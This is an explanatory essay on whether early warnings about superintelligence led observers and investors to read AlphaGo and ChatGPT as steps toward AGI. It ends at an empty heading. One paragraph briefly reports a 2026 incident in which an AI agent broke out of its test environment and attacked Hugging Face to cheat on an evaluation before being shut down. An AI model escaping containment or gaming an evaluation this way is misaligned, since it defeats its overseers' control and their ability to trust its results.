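# How warnings about superintelligence shaped the reading of AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI

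## Background: AGI, superintelligence and the dispute over what drove investment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions vary, which affects how close a given system seems to come. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as autonomous systems that can perform the most economically valuable work. A product that handles office tasks well looks closer to AGI under that definition than under one that also requires, for example, learning an unfamiliar trade from scratch. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who write about it expect it to follow AGI, possibly soon after, because a machine that can do research could also do research on better machines.

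Over roughly the past fifteen years, companies that name AGI as their goal have attracted a great deal of money and many talented researchers. People disagree about why. Much of the disagreement is over whether a small body of writing that warned about AGI helped bring it closer.

A risk argument is a published argument that AGI or superintelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. A demonstration is a public display of what an AI system can do, such as a match, a product release or a test result. Two demonstrations come up constantly in the dispute. AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, could converse and write on nearly any subject and quickly gained a mass audience. People can interpret either event as evidence of progress toward AGI (an AGI reading)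 or as a result about one game or one product (a narrow reading).

### The writing, from 1965 to 2014

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the version of the argument that later writers adopted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

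Later risk arguments grow out of that proviso, but Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. According to Gizmodo, people rarely leave out the explosion passage when they discuss AI and the singularity.

The worry predates Good. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traced it back to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race, and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas grew gradually over decades as they passed between many people. This matters for assigning blame because, if many people were converging on the same idea, removing any one of them would have changed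 less.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the word "singularity", which he credited to John von Neumann, for the point past which existing models of the world stop working. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. He also listed "symptoms" that would appear beforehand, such as automation replacing higher and higher level jobs, so his readers had in advance a list of events that would count as signs. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because the economic and military advantage of each advance is too great to leave to someone else.

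Ray Kurzweil made a similar but more optimistic forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human extinction, contrasts Kurzweil's confidence in human control with Vinge's concern. Both men believed that AGI was possible fairly soon and would matter enormously, and a reader could absorb that belief from either of them.

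The people who later became central to the risk arguments came out of the same discussions. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over Vinge's singularity on an internet mailing list. Vinge took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then at the start of his career. Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2008. His organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), became one of the best known for warning about AI. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, it moved over the same period from trying to create friendly AI to trying to reduce the risk of unfriendly AI.

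In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on their blog whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake everyone else. They argued it again in person in 2011, and the institute published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at the business plan of UberTool, a company that intends to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can burst out and dominate most industries. With gains that large, he observed, even a very tiny probability of success might entice you to invest. He then asked what could justify even that probability. Hanson was a sceptic and meant this as a challenge, but his example shows how close the risk argument is to an investment pitch, because the chance of world domination that makes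 such a machine frightening can also make it attractive to an investor at some price.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control by default, so people should solve the control problem before anyone builds one. The *New Yorker* ran a long profile of him, "The Doomsday Invention" (Khatchadourian 2015), in November 2015, about four months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

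### Three accounts of why money and talent moved

The simplest account of AI investment is that impressive demonstrations caught the attention of investors and researchers, and resources followed. This fits the timing of the largest sums, which came after ChatGPT. It also fits ordinary customers, since someone who wants a program to draft letters needs no opinion about superintelligence. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured the world in 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that admirers mobbed him for selfies and startup advice. It seems unlikely that many of them had become interested in AI through I. J. Good's writing on superintelligence.

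Demonstrations do not easily explain the earlier investment. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014, and Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI the following year (Fortune, 2023), both before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, by the journalist Gregory, reports that in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever was already writing to Musk that the company should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Those who credit demonstrations for the investment can fairly reply that DeepMind had shown a program learning to play Atari games before Google bought it. But impressing experts does not always bring money. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in one session. He impressed the whole field, but by the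 early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. This is one case from another branch of computing, so it proves little about AI.

A rival account is that arguments about superintelligence drove the investment. On this view, the people who took superintelligence seriously, most of them because it frightened them, founded and funded the AGI companies when few others would. The best-known testimony comes from Altman, who posted in February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same post, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many of his colleagues in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, says he approached a couple of AI companies, including DeepMind, because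 he thought they should know the safety argument.

This account is right about the early period. When AGI was a fringe subject, most people willing to spend money or a career on it already had a reason to think it possible and important, and the risk arguments supplied one. Testimony such as Altman's also comes from someone who was directly involved.

Altman's claim needs some discounting. He was answering a man who had publicly accused him and his peers of endangering everyone, and telling such a critic that he did more than anyone to cause the problem is an effective jab whether or not it is accurate. Fortune's article on the firing gives a different motive for OpenAI's founding, the fear that Google's lead would become a monopoly. The two motives overlap, because a monopoly on AI is only worth founding a rival laboratory over if you already think AI will be very important. The larger problem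 is that the arguments about superintelligence are old. Good published in 1965 and Vinge in 1993, and neither set off anything like the recent rush of investment, which is hard to explain if arguments alone were enough.

The third account combines the other two, holding that the arguments shaped how people read the demonstrations. Because of earlier writing, some observers saw a Go match or a chatbot as a stage on the way to AGI. Otherwise, they might have simply admired a strong Go program, and the writing would have stayed a curiosity if there had been no demonstrations. The account therefore claims complementarity, meaning that the two causes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

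A recent incident illustrates the divergence the claim describes. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk, reacting to a post about recent advances that included the attack, wrote "We are in the Singularity", and Altman said much the same on a podcast around that time. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, saw the same attack as models trying to finish a task that humans had assigned, and noted that OpenAI was able to shut them down. He thought the singularity would require an AI to set its own goals, which in his view these models had not done. The three men seem to agree on the basic facts but fit them into different stories they already held about AI. We can't tell from the incident where each man got his story, and Altman has a commercial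 interest in his.

The accounts can be distinguished, at least in principle. If the demonstrations were enough on their own, people who had never encountered the risk arguments should have interpreted AlphaGo and ChatGPT in much the same way as people who had. If the arguments were enough on their own, AGI projects should have attracted money even without impressive demonstrations. If the combined account is right, people who already knew the arguments should have been more likely to see the demonstrations as steps toward AGI, and the arguments should have influenced few people before the demonstrations appeared.

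Observers may have brought a frame to the demonstrations, as the combined account holds, but got it from Kurzweil's optimism, science fiction or the companies' own statements rather than from the warnings. That would undercut the combined account while keeping much of its structure. Fortune, in a profile from the months after ChatGPT's release, reported that Altman saw the technology as a step toward AGI and had tweeted that AGI is "probably necessary for humanity to survive". The tweet is very close to Good's opening sentence, and it is a case for building AGI. A person who learned to expect AGI from statements like this one would see the demonstrations as steps toward it without any influence from the warnings.

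### Why it matters to people who give warnings

Critics now regularly accuse people who warn about AI of having sped up its development. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that those who announced imminent AGI gave the companies "essentially free publicity", made them far more powerful than they deserve to be, and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to national survival. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) goes further and counts the people who warn of extinction among the industry's biggest champions. Marcus presents his charge as a judgement and gives no evidence about which investors or officials acted on which warnings. He also thinks very little of the models' abilities, but his charge doesn't depend on that, because warnings could have helped the companies gain power whether the technology was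 weak or strong.

Whether the charge is fair depends on which account is right. If the demonstrations were sufficient, the warnings made little difference to the pace, and people who give them have nothing to apologise for, though they also have reason to doubt that warnings can slow it much. If the arguments were sufficient, the warnings backfired badly, and silence might have been better. On the combined account, the same essay might have almost no effect in a year without striking results and a large one in the months around a major release, when its effect may also depend on which part readers take away. Marcus's complaint is mostly about the claim that AGI is near. A writer who accepted that complaint could still argue that AGI would be dangerous while saying much less about when it will come.

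Some defenders of the warnings answer on different grounds. On a forum popular with AI safety researchers, evalu rejects the suggestion that it would have been better never to draw attention to AGI, arguing that concern about AI would probably have arisen anyway, among people who reasoned less carefully about it. This may well be true, but it concerns the quality of the safety movement, and someone could accept it and still think the warnings brought AGI forward by years.

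The question has also become more pressing as the warnings reach more people and more money is at stake. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another company that develops frontier AI models, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), his post passed 100 million views within days, although more senior people had made much the same case several times since 2023. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to the AI narrative, and American companies and officials fear losing ground to China if they slow down alone, which is close to what Vinge expected in 1993. Many of Coxon's readers had probably used a chatbot that week, while Good's readers in 1965 had no working system to compare with his argument.

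## How prior writing can change what a demonstration seems to show

When a program beats a human champion, people who saw the same moves and the same result can still disagree about what happened. The sociologist Erving Goffman organised *Frame Analysis* (1974) around a question that people have to answer in every situation: "what is it that's going on here?" (as given in Persson, *Framing Social Interaction*, 2019). Goffman thought that people answer it by applying frames, or "schemata of interpretation". They use these to "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what they meet (quoted in *Methods of Analysis*, 2019).

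In the dispute about AI, a frame is a prior account that an observer uses to judge what kind of event something is and what matters about it. Someone who knows Go but nothing about AI already has a frame in which a computer's victory is the arrival of a very strong new player. Someone who has read Vinge's list of symptoms has another, in which the win may be an early sign of something much larger.

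A frame can guide what people do even when it is wrong. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) retells the case of the Mann Gulch fire of 1949. The firefighters who died there held on to their equipment and kept trying the techniques from their training. Their foreman dropped his tools, lit a fire to clear a safe patch, and survived there while the larger fire passed. The training had presumably served the men well at other fires, so a response that comes from training may be right or wrong. Likewise, tracing the reading of AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI to a frame doesn't settle whether that reading is correct.

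*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that communication researchers use most often. To frame something is to pick out some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do. Bostrom's warning covers all four: the problem is a machine that outthinks its makers, the cause and the blame lie with developers who build it too early, and the remedy is to solve the control problem first.

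Entman also separates the frame in a text from the frame in the reader's mind, and points out that they need not match. A warning could therefore backfire. A reader might accept Bostrom's account of how powerful the machine would be, ignore his remedy and found a company. Or the reader might accept the remedy too, and decide that he is the right person to apply it by building the machine first.

### Persuasion, agenda-setting, hype and self-fulfilling prophecy

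In the best-known framing experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Entman reports that 72% chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that the certain option became 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

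The AI case is different because calling a program "a step toward AGI" instead of "a strong Go program" adds a forecast, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, call the disease experiment equivalence framing and use "emphasis framing" for messages that differ in content. They consider Entman's definition "too loose to have practical value" because it lets researchers count almost any difference between two messages as framing, even when one message simply has better arguments.

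That criticism applies to the claim about AI. Bostrom gives reasons, and if they convinced someone in 2014 that AGI was possible, he persuaded that person. Framing came later, if at all, when the person watched a match and applied the belief to it. Persuasion and framing are separate in principle because they happen at different times, but they are harder to tell apart in testimony, since people who credit a book with changing how they saw AlphaGo could mean either one.

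Agenda-setting occurs when heavier coverage of an issue leads people to see that issue as more important (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016, *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*). *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) describes the difference between agenda-setting and framing as "whether we think about an issue and how we think about it". ChatGPT could have made people think more about AI while most of them thought mainly about homework and office work, so a surge in coverage is not evidence that people saw it as a step toward AGI.

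Scheufele and Tewksbury add that a frame has no effect if the audience has no concept of the thing it invokes and the message doesn't explain it. Cacciatore and colleagues likewise expect a frame to work only on people who already hold a matching schema. If this carries over from political news, where researchers developed it, an executive who calls a product a step toward AGI will get little response from an audience that has never heard of AGI, unless he explains the idea. Press coverage of a demonstration can also explain it, in which case the audience gets the frame along with the demonstration and needs no earlier reading.

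Hype promises more than the evidence supports, whereas a frame need not promise or exaggerate anything. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes ordinary hype as short-lived excitement around a product or breakthrough that makes people feel the opportunity is about to close. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks AGI attracts "deep hype", whose promises lie so far in the future that nobody can check them now, so it survives disappointments that would end ordinary hype. On this account, both frightening and hopeful forecasts feed deep hype.

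A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that brings about the event it predicts, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A frame could change how everyone interprets a Go match without making AGI more likely. For the AGI reading to be self-fulfilling, people who accepted it would also have to put in money and work that produced more capable systems. If that happened, some later demonstrations were partly products of the earlier writing, which complicates the comparison between writing and demonstrations. ChatGPT is an example if Altman was right about Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI.

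### Why a demonstration needs an account of what it stands for

Companies have long known that audiences need help interpreting a demonstration. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe one they built at the software company SunSoft for a technology called NEO. They call it primarily a marketing tool, not a product, and discuss its story alongside its visual design. Goffman used the term "keying" for modeling one activity on another while understanding it as something else, as actors do when they stage a fight. A software demonstration is keyed in this sense because the presenter acts out a working day that the customer might have after buying the system, leaving the customer to imagine the rest.

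A match between a program and a champion has a real result, but the company also stages it as a sign of what its methods can do elsewhere. The result doesn't show whether those methods could extend to other board games, to scientific problems or to everything people do with their minds. Observers need some account of how the game relates to these other tasks, and they can get it from the company, from journalists or from something they read years before.

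Belsunces Gonçalves, drawing on van Lente, Spitters and Peine, reports that technologies with vague or general uses generate more varied expectations than technologies with one narrow use. The more general technologies also recover better from failure, because supporters can move their hopes to another application. Insulin, by contrast, has too specific a purpose for anyone to change the promise after a disappointment. AGI is about as general as a technology can be, so almost any impressive result can count in its favour and few failures count decisively against it.

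Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that people within science and technology treat as if it were established, and which gains authority from that setting. He argues that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI (systems that produce text and images). One of his examples is a 2020 OpenAI paper suggesting that language models perform better as they get larger. ChatGPT's success seemed to confirm this, and some of the resulting confidence passed to the much more distant claim that such systems will become generally intelligent. The paper and ChatGPT's success are both observable, but concluding that they lead to AGI requires an account of what larger models eventually become, and earlier writing could have influenced that account.

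Belsunces Gonçalves counts the warnings as part of the fiction too. He places Bostrom and Yudkowsky alongside Kurzweil and Altman as people whose forecasts, hopeful or terrible, make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable. His claim is about the belief that AGI is near and momentous, which Vinge and Kurzweil shared. The argument is plausible, but it rests on statements by prominent people in the field, which don't show what anyone in the audience came to believe. He also asserts that AGI is not technically feasible, but the account of framing doesn't depend on this, since prior writing could have determined who noticed early even if AGI is feasible and close.

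### Supplying a hypothesis, defining the evidence and raising the stakes

Prior writing could change an observer's response in at least three ways, and they have different consequences for who deserves credit or blame.

The most basic effect of prior writing is to supply the hypothesis that AGI may be near. A person who has never considered this hypothesis can't come to think it more likely after watching a match. Warnings were one source of it, but there were others from early on. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Gubrud had already used the term. Belsunces Gonçalves describes Goertzel as an early transhumanist who openly opposes regulating AGI. The term therefore became established partly through an enthusiast's book. This matters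 because, as Entman notes, a widely accepted term can carry a frame, and people who avoid the term risk not being understood.

Earlier writing can also define what would count as evidence of progress toward AGI, because there is still no agreed way to measure it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a framework, and gives the lack of a clear way to measure general intelligence as one reason it is hard to know how close AGI is. An observer without a measure might use an informal list of signs, like Vinge's. The quality of such a list depends on whether its author would also have accepted some results as evidence against AGI being near. If a writer treats a win as a sign that AGI is near and a loss as no evidence at all, the results can only make readers more confident.

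Finally, prior writing can make AGI seem more consequential, whether or not it also makes AGI seem more likely. If AGI would transform or end human civilisation, even a small probability of it can justify action that would otherwise look eccentric. Hanson's UberTool investor reasons this way. The same reasoning can push people in opposite directions, so that one person with a 5% estimate starts a safety institute and another starts a laboratory.

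### An invented example

A made-up example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a program is about to play a human champion. Two observers agree that the program has a 50% chance of winning if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is not, so a win is five times as likely if AGI is near. Their only difference is that the first has read the warnings and puts the chance that AGI is near at 5%, while the second has not read them and puts it at 0.1%.

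Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is:

odds after the win = odds before the win × (chance of a win if AGI is near ÷ chance of a win if it is not)

The reader starts with odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by five gives 0.263, a probability of about 21%. The non-reader starts with odds of about 0.001 and ends with about 0.005, a probability of about 0.5%. Suppose also that people change jobs or invest only when they put the chance above 10%.

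| Observer | Before the win | How much likelier a win is if AGI is near | After the win | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 5% | 5 times | about 21% | Only after the win |
| Non-reader | 0.1% | 5 times | about 0.5% | No |
| Reader who builds Go programs | 5% | Equally likely either way | 5% | No |

In this example, only a person who has both read the earlier writing and learned of the win passes 10%. Someone who has only read the writing is at 5%, and someone who has only learned of the win is at 0.5%.

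The third observer has read the same books but knows the game and its software well, and expected programs to reach champion level around this time whether or not AGI was close. She puts the chance of a win at 50% either way, so a win multiplies the odds by one and her estimate stays at 5%. A loss shouldn't change her estimate either, so she can't dismiss a win after having said that a loss would prove AGI distant. The ordinary reader, by contrast, should lower the estimate from 5% to about 3% after a loss.

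A good objection to this example is that the win multiplies the odds by five for both the reader and the non-reader, so it moves both by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplying into adding). The writing has therefore changed the observer's starting odds but not what the win shows, and the joint effect seems to come from the arbitrary 10% threshold.

The objection is right that the two observers learn the same amount from the win. But the claim is about how people invested, and people don't invest in proportion to log-odds. Suppose an investor with no threshold puts in one dollar for every percentage point of probability. Without the writing or the win, he invests 10 cents. The writing alone adds $4.90 and the win alone adds about 40 cents, but together they add almost $21, roughly four times the sum of their separate effects. A threshold strengthens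 this interaction, but the writing and the win reinforce each other even without one, because people deciding how much to bet usually care about the probability itself.

The writing may also change what the win shows to an observer. Suppose the non-reader sees the match as a result about Go and thinks a win equally likely whether or not AGI is near. The reader, having learned from the writing to treat such wins as signs, thinks a win five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. The win then raises the reader's confidence that AGI is near and leaves the non-reader's unchanged, so their updates differ on any scale, including log-odds. This stronger version of the claim is closer to what people usually mean by framing, and it requires evidence about how observers reasoned as well as how confident they were.

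The example also depends on the reader's threshold for acting. If the threshold is low enough, the writing is enough by itself. If acting is worthwhile whenever the probability times the gain exceeds the cost, a reader who comes to believe that the gain is ten times larger has a threshold of 1% instead of 10%, and acts at 5% without waiting for any match. This may describe the people who funded AGI companies before AlphaGo.

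With more demonstrations, the writing becomes less necessary. To reach 10%, the non-reader needs evidence about 111 times likelier if AGI is near than if it is not. Three independent results as strong as the win would give a factor of 125, so he would invest two demonstrations later than the reader did. In that case, the writing only made the investment happen sooner. Real demonstrations are rarely independent, though. Many use similar methods, so someone who discounts one will have reason to discount the next.

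Warnings and demonstrations also reinforce each other only if AGI seems unlikely to begin with. Suppose someone already puts the probability of AGI at 50%, and an essay and a demonstration would each multiply the odds by five. Either one would raise the probability to about 83%, and both together would raise it to about 96%, which is a smaller gain than the two separate gains added up. So warnings and demonstrations should reinforce each other most while few people take AGI seriously, and partly duplicate each other once many do.

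To raise someone's estimate from 0.1% to 5%, the writing has to multiply the odds by more than 50, which is ten times the effect of the match. A book can do that for someone who had never considered the question. But people who buy books about superintelligence often already found it plausible, and the reading may have added much less for them.

### Five premises and what would refute them

The claim that the warnings led people to see demonstrations as steps toward AGI, and that this mattered, breaks into five premises:

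1. Exposure: the writing came first and reached the observers.
2. Ambiguity: a narrow reading of the demonstration was available to them.
3. Uptake: people who had met the writing took the AGI reading more often than people who had not.
4. Dependence: without the warnings, they would not have taken it.
5. Consequence: the reading moved money, careers or policy.

The claim is true only if all five are, so it can be quite doubtful even when each looks likely. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be about 33%. They are probably not independent, but the same caution applies.

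If the investors and researchers who saw AlphaGo as a step toward AGI first read Bostrom because of the match, his writing could not have shaped their first response to it. Letters, talks and reading lists from before the match are much better evidence of when they read him than later recollection, which can easily get the order wrong. Published accounts can also get the order of events wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper puts the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments six days after Altman's Senate testimony, even though it dates the letter to March and the testimony to May.

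A demonstration would not be ambiguous if well-informed people, whatever they had read, had no reasonable alternative to seeing it as a step toward AGI. History suggests that a narrower reading usually exists. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) discusses the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it. It quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that each success in the field met "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec considers this habit a prejudice. If he is right, the narrower reading may sometimes be available only because people will always offer it. For a demonstration to be ambiguous, a careful observer must be able to defend the narrower reading with what was known at the time.

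People can also hold both readings at once. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe research by Edy and Meirick, who found that audiences combined elements of a "war" frame and a "crime" frame for the September 11 attacks instead of choosing one. Someone could similarly use ChatGPT as a writing aid and regard it as a step toward AGI, and a survey that made them choose one reading would not record both.

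Comparing people who had and hadn't encountered the warnings about superintelligence would test whether the warnings changed how people interpreted AI demonstrations, and finding no difference would refute that claim. Anthis and colleagues interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT, with 13 people taking part both times. Interviewing the same people before and after a demonstration is roughly the right design, but a test would also need a larger group and a record of what each person had read by 2021. Entman argues that frames have the most influence on people who know little about the alternatives, so if the warnings had an effect, they should have influenced investors more than specialists in Go programs. If only specialists saw the demonstrations as steps toward AGI, that would suggest that technical knowledge was responsible.

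Dependence is the hardest to establish, because uptake can occur without it. Readers of warnings might have adopted the AGI reading more often because they were already inclined to. The shared premise could also have reached them through optimistic writing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in 2024. Altman's essay moves from people learning to "melt sand" to increasingly capable AI, as though one led naturally to the other. The essays came too late to influence anyone's first reaction to AlphaGo or ChatGPT, but they show that optimistic writing can present AGI as the obvious destination without relying on the warnings.

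Some people may see a demonstration as a step toward AGI without having read anything about superintelligence. Krašovec recalls that users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, formed emotional attachments to it and credited it with feelings. Believing that a program has feelings is different from believing that it is progress toward AGI, but the first belief may make the second easier. The best evidence that the AGI interpretation doesn't depend on the warnings would be a group who had read only optimistic writing, or none, and adopted that interpretation as often as those who had read the warnings. Evidence that it does depend on them would be people with similar backgrounds and interests who differed mainly in whether they had come across the warnings, and who then disagreed about what the demonstration meant.

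People's stated beliefs about AGI do not show that those beliefs affected their decisions. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that narratives about AI shape decisions and eventually have material effects. This is likely in general, but it does not identify any particular decision. If records showed that investors who saw the demonstrations as steps toward AGI invested no more than those who expected an ordinary software business, that would be strong evidence against such an effect. Belsunces Gonçalves points to the $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank that OpenAI announced in April 2025, with AGI research as its explicit purpose. But OpenAI already had a product with a mass audience by then, and an investor could have joined for that reason alone. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profits.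 An investor who accepted that definition could believe in AGI while predicting only large profits.

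## Who had read about superintelligence before the demonstrations

Testing the exposure premise means finding out what particular people had read, and when. The people to check are the handful of founders and investors who made most of the decisions that created DeepMind and OpenAI before AlphaGo's match in March 2016. Nearly all of them left some dated record of what they believed about AGI.

These people could refute the premise, but they can't do much to prove that the reading mattered, because a list of people who founded or funded AGI companies leaves out everybody who read the same books and didn't do either. Finding that nine in ten of the founders had read about superintelligence beforehand would be striking if only one in twenty of their peers had, but it would be almost no evidence if eight in ten had.

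### The founders of DeepMind

Shane Legg has the longest record. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He later told TIME that he had made this forecast more than two decades before that conversation, as a software engineer who had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took it seriously enough to go back to university, where he started a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003 and wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

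Legg told TIME this in 2023, but his doctorate, his thesis title and the 2011 interview are all on record from years earlier. They fit his account and show that he had the idea of AGI before AlphaGo.

The book Legg credits was a hopeful one, and by his own account his hope came before his concern about the danger. His former boss, Ben Goertzel, promoted AGI in his own writing. In March 2010, Legg gave a seminar on what neuroscience offers people who want to design AGI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). But in the 2011 interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction in the period just after human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

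The interviewer also asked Legg which milestone would convince him that human-level AI was about five years away. Legg called the question difficult, but said we would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. Two years later, DeepMind showed a program that learned Atari games from the screen. Legg had said in advance what kind of demonstration would count, and then helped to produce one, though it fell short of his full test because DeepMind trained the program afresh for each game. This is a very clear case of a person holding a frame before the event. People who already believed in AGI also chose what to demonstrate, so the demonstration was not independent of the frame.

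Legg told TIME that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". Anyone hired after such an interview had therefore heard about AGI and its risks before seeing DeepMind's later results as an employee.

*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how Demis Hassabis took up neuroscience after his video-game studio folded and had settled on building AGI by the end of his doctorate. He met Legg at University College London in 2009. In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Harry Stebbings, he recalls that Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive, at a time when almost nobody was working in AI and everyone thought it a dead end. *Book review*, a LessWrong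 review of Mallaby's book, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared that crowd's assumption that AI would be safest if a single project got far ahead of everyone else. He imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence.

The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, seems to have worried about AI without ever expecting superintelligence. According to the Millicosm essay, while his partners talked about life extension and protein folding, he asked nurses what they needed and learned that it was better pagers. The LessWrong review describes him as consistently concerned about AI's risks, and as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

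### The summit, the introduction and Thiel's money

Hassabis and Legg went to America in 2010 to raise money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis spoke there that August about approaches to building AGI, according to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*. According to the Millicosm account, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first backer. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also writes that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

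Yudkowsky could help with an introduction because he knew Thiel, and it would have been just as useful if Thiel had never read about AI risk. The writing about superintelligence contributed a conference where two unknown researchers could talk to rich people about AGI without embarrassment. If Hassabis is right that everyone else thought AI was a dead end, there can't have been many such places. But the conference attracted both people who longed for the singularity and people who dreaded it, so DeepMind's finding money there doesn't show which group it owed.

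Thiel's reasons were different. According to the LessWrong review, he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was clearly contrarian, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, though that was the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto that sent technology companies looking for AI researchers.

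Thiel does not fit the combined account well. He knew of the idea of AGI early, but stopped investing when striking results arrived. The invented investor in the previous section invested more as he grew more confident, but real investors compare their own estimate with the price, which depends on what everyone else thinks. Suppose a believer puts the chance of AGI at 5% when the market puts it at 0.1%. If share prices are proportional to the market's estimate, he can buy at a fiftieth of what he thinks the shares are worth. If a demonstration then raises his estimate to 21% and the market's to 10%, he is far more convinced, but the shares now cost about half of what he thinks they are worth, and he may well find a better bargain elsewhere. Demonstrations can therefore push early believers out of the market while drawing in people who never read the early writing.

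Jaan Tallinn was the DeepMind investor whose interest most clearly came from the warnings about superintelligence. He approached the company because of the safety argument but did not take part in the first funding round. His fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### Three bidders for one company

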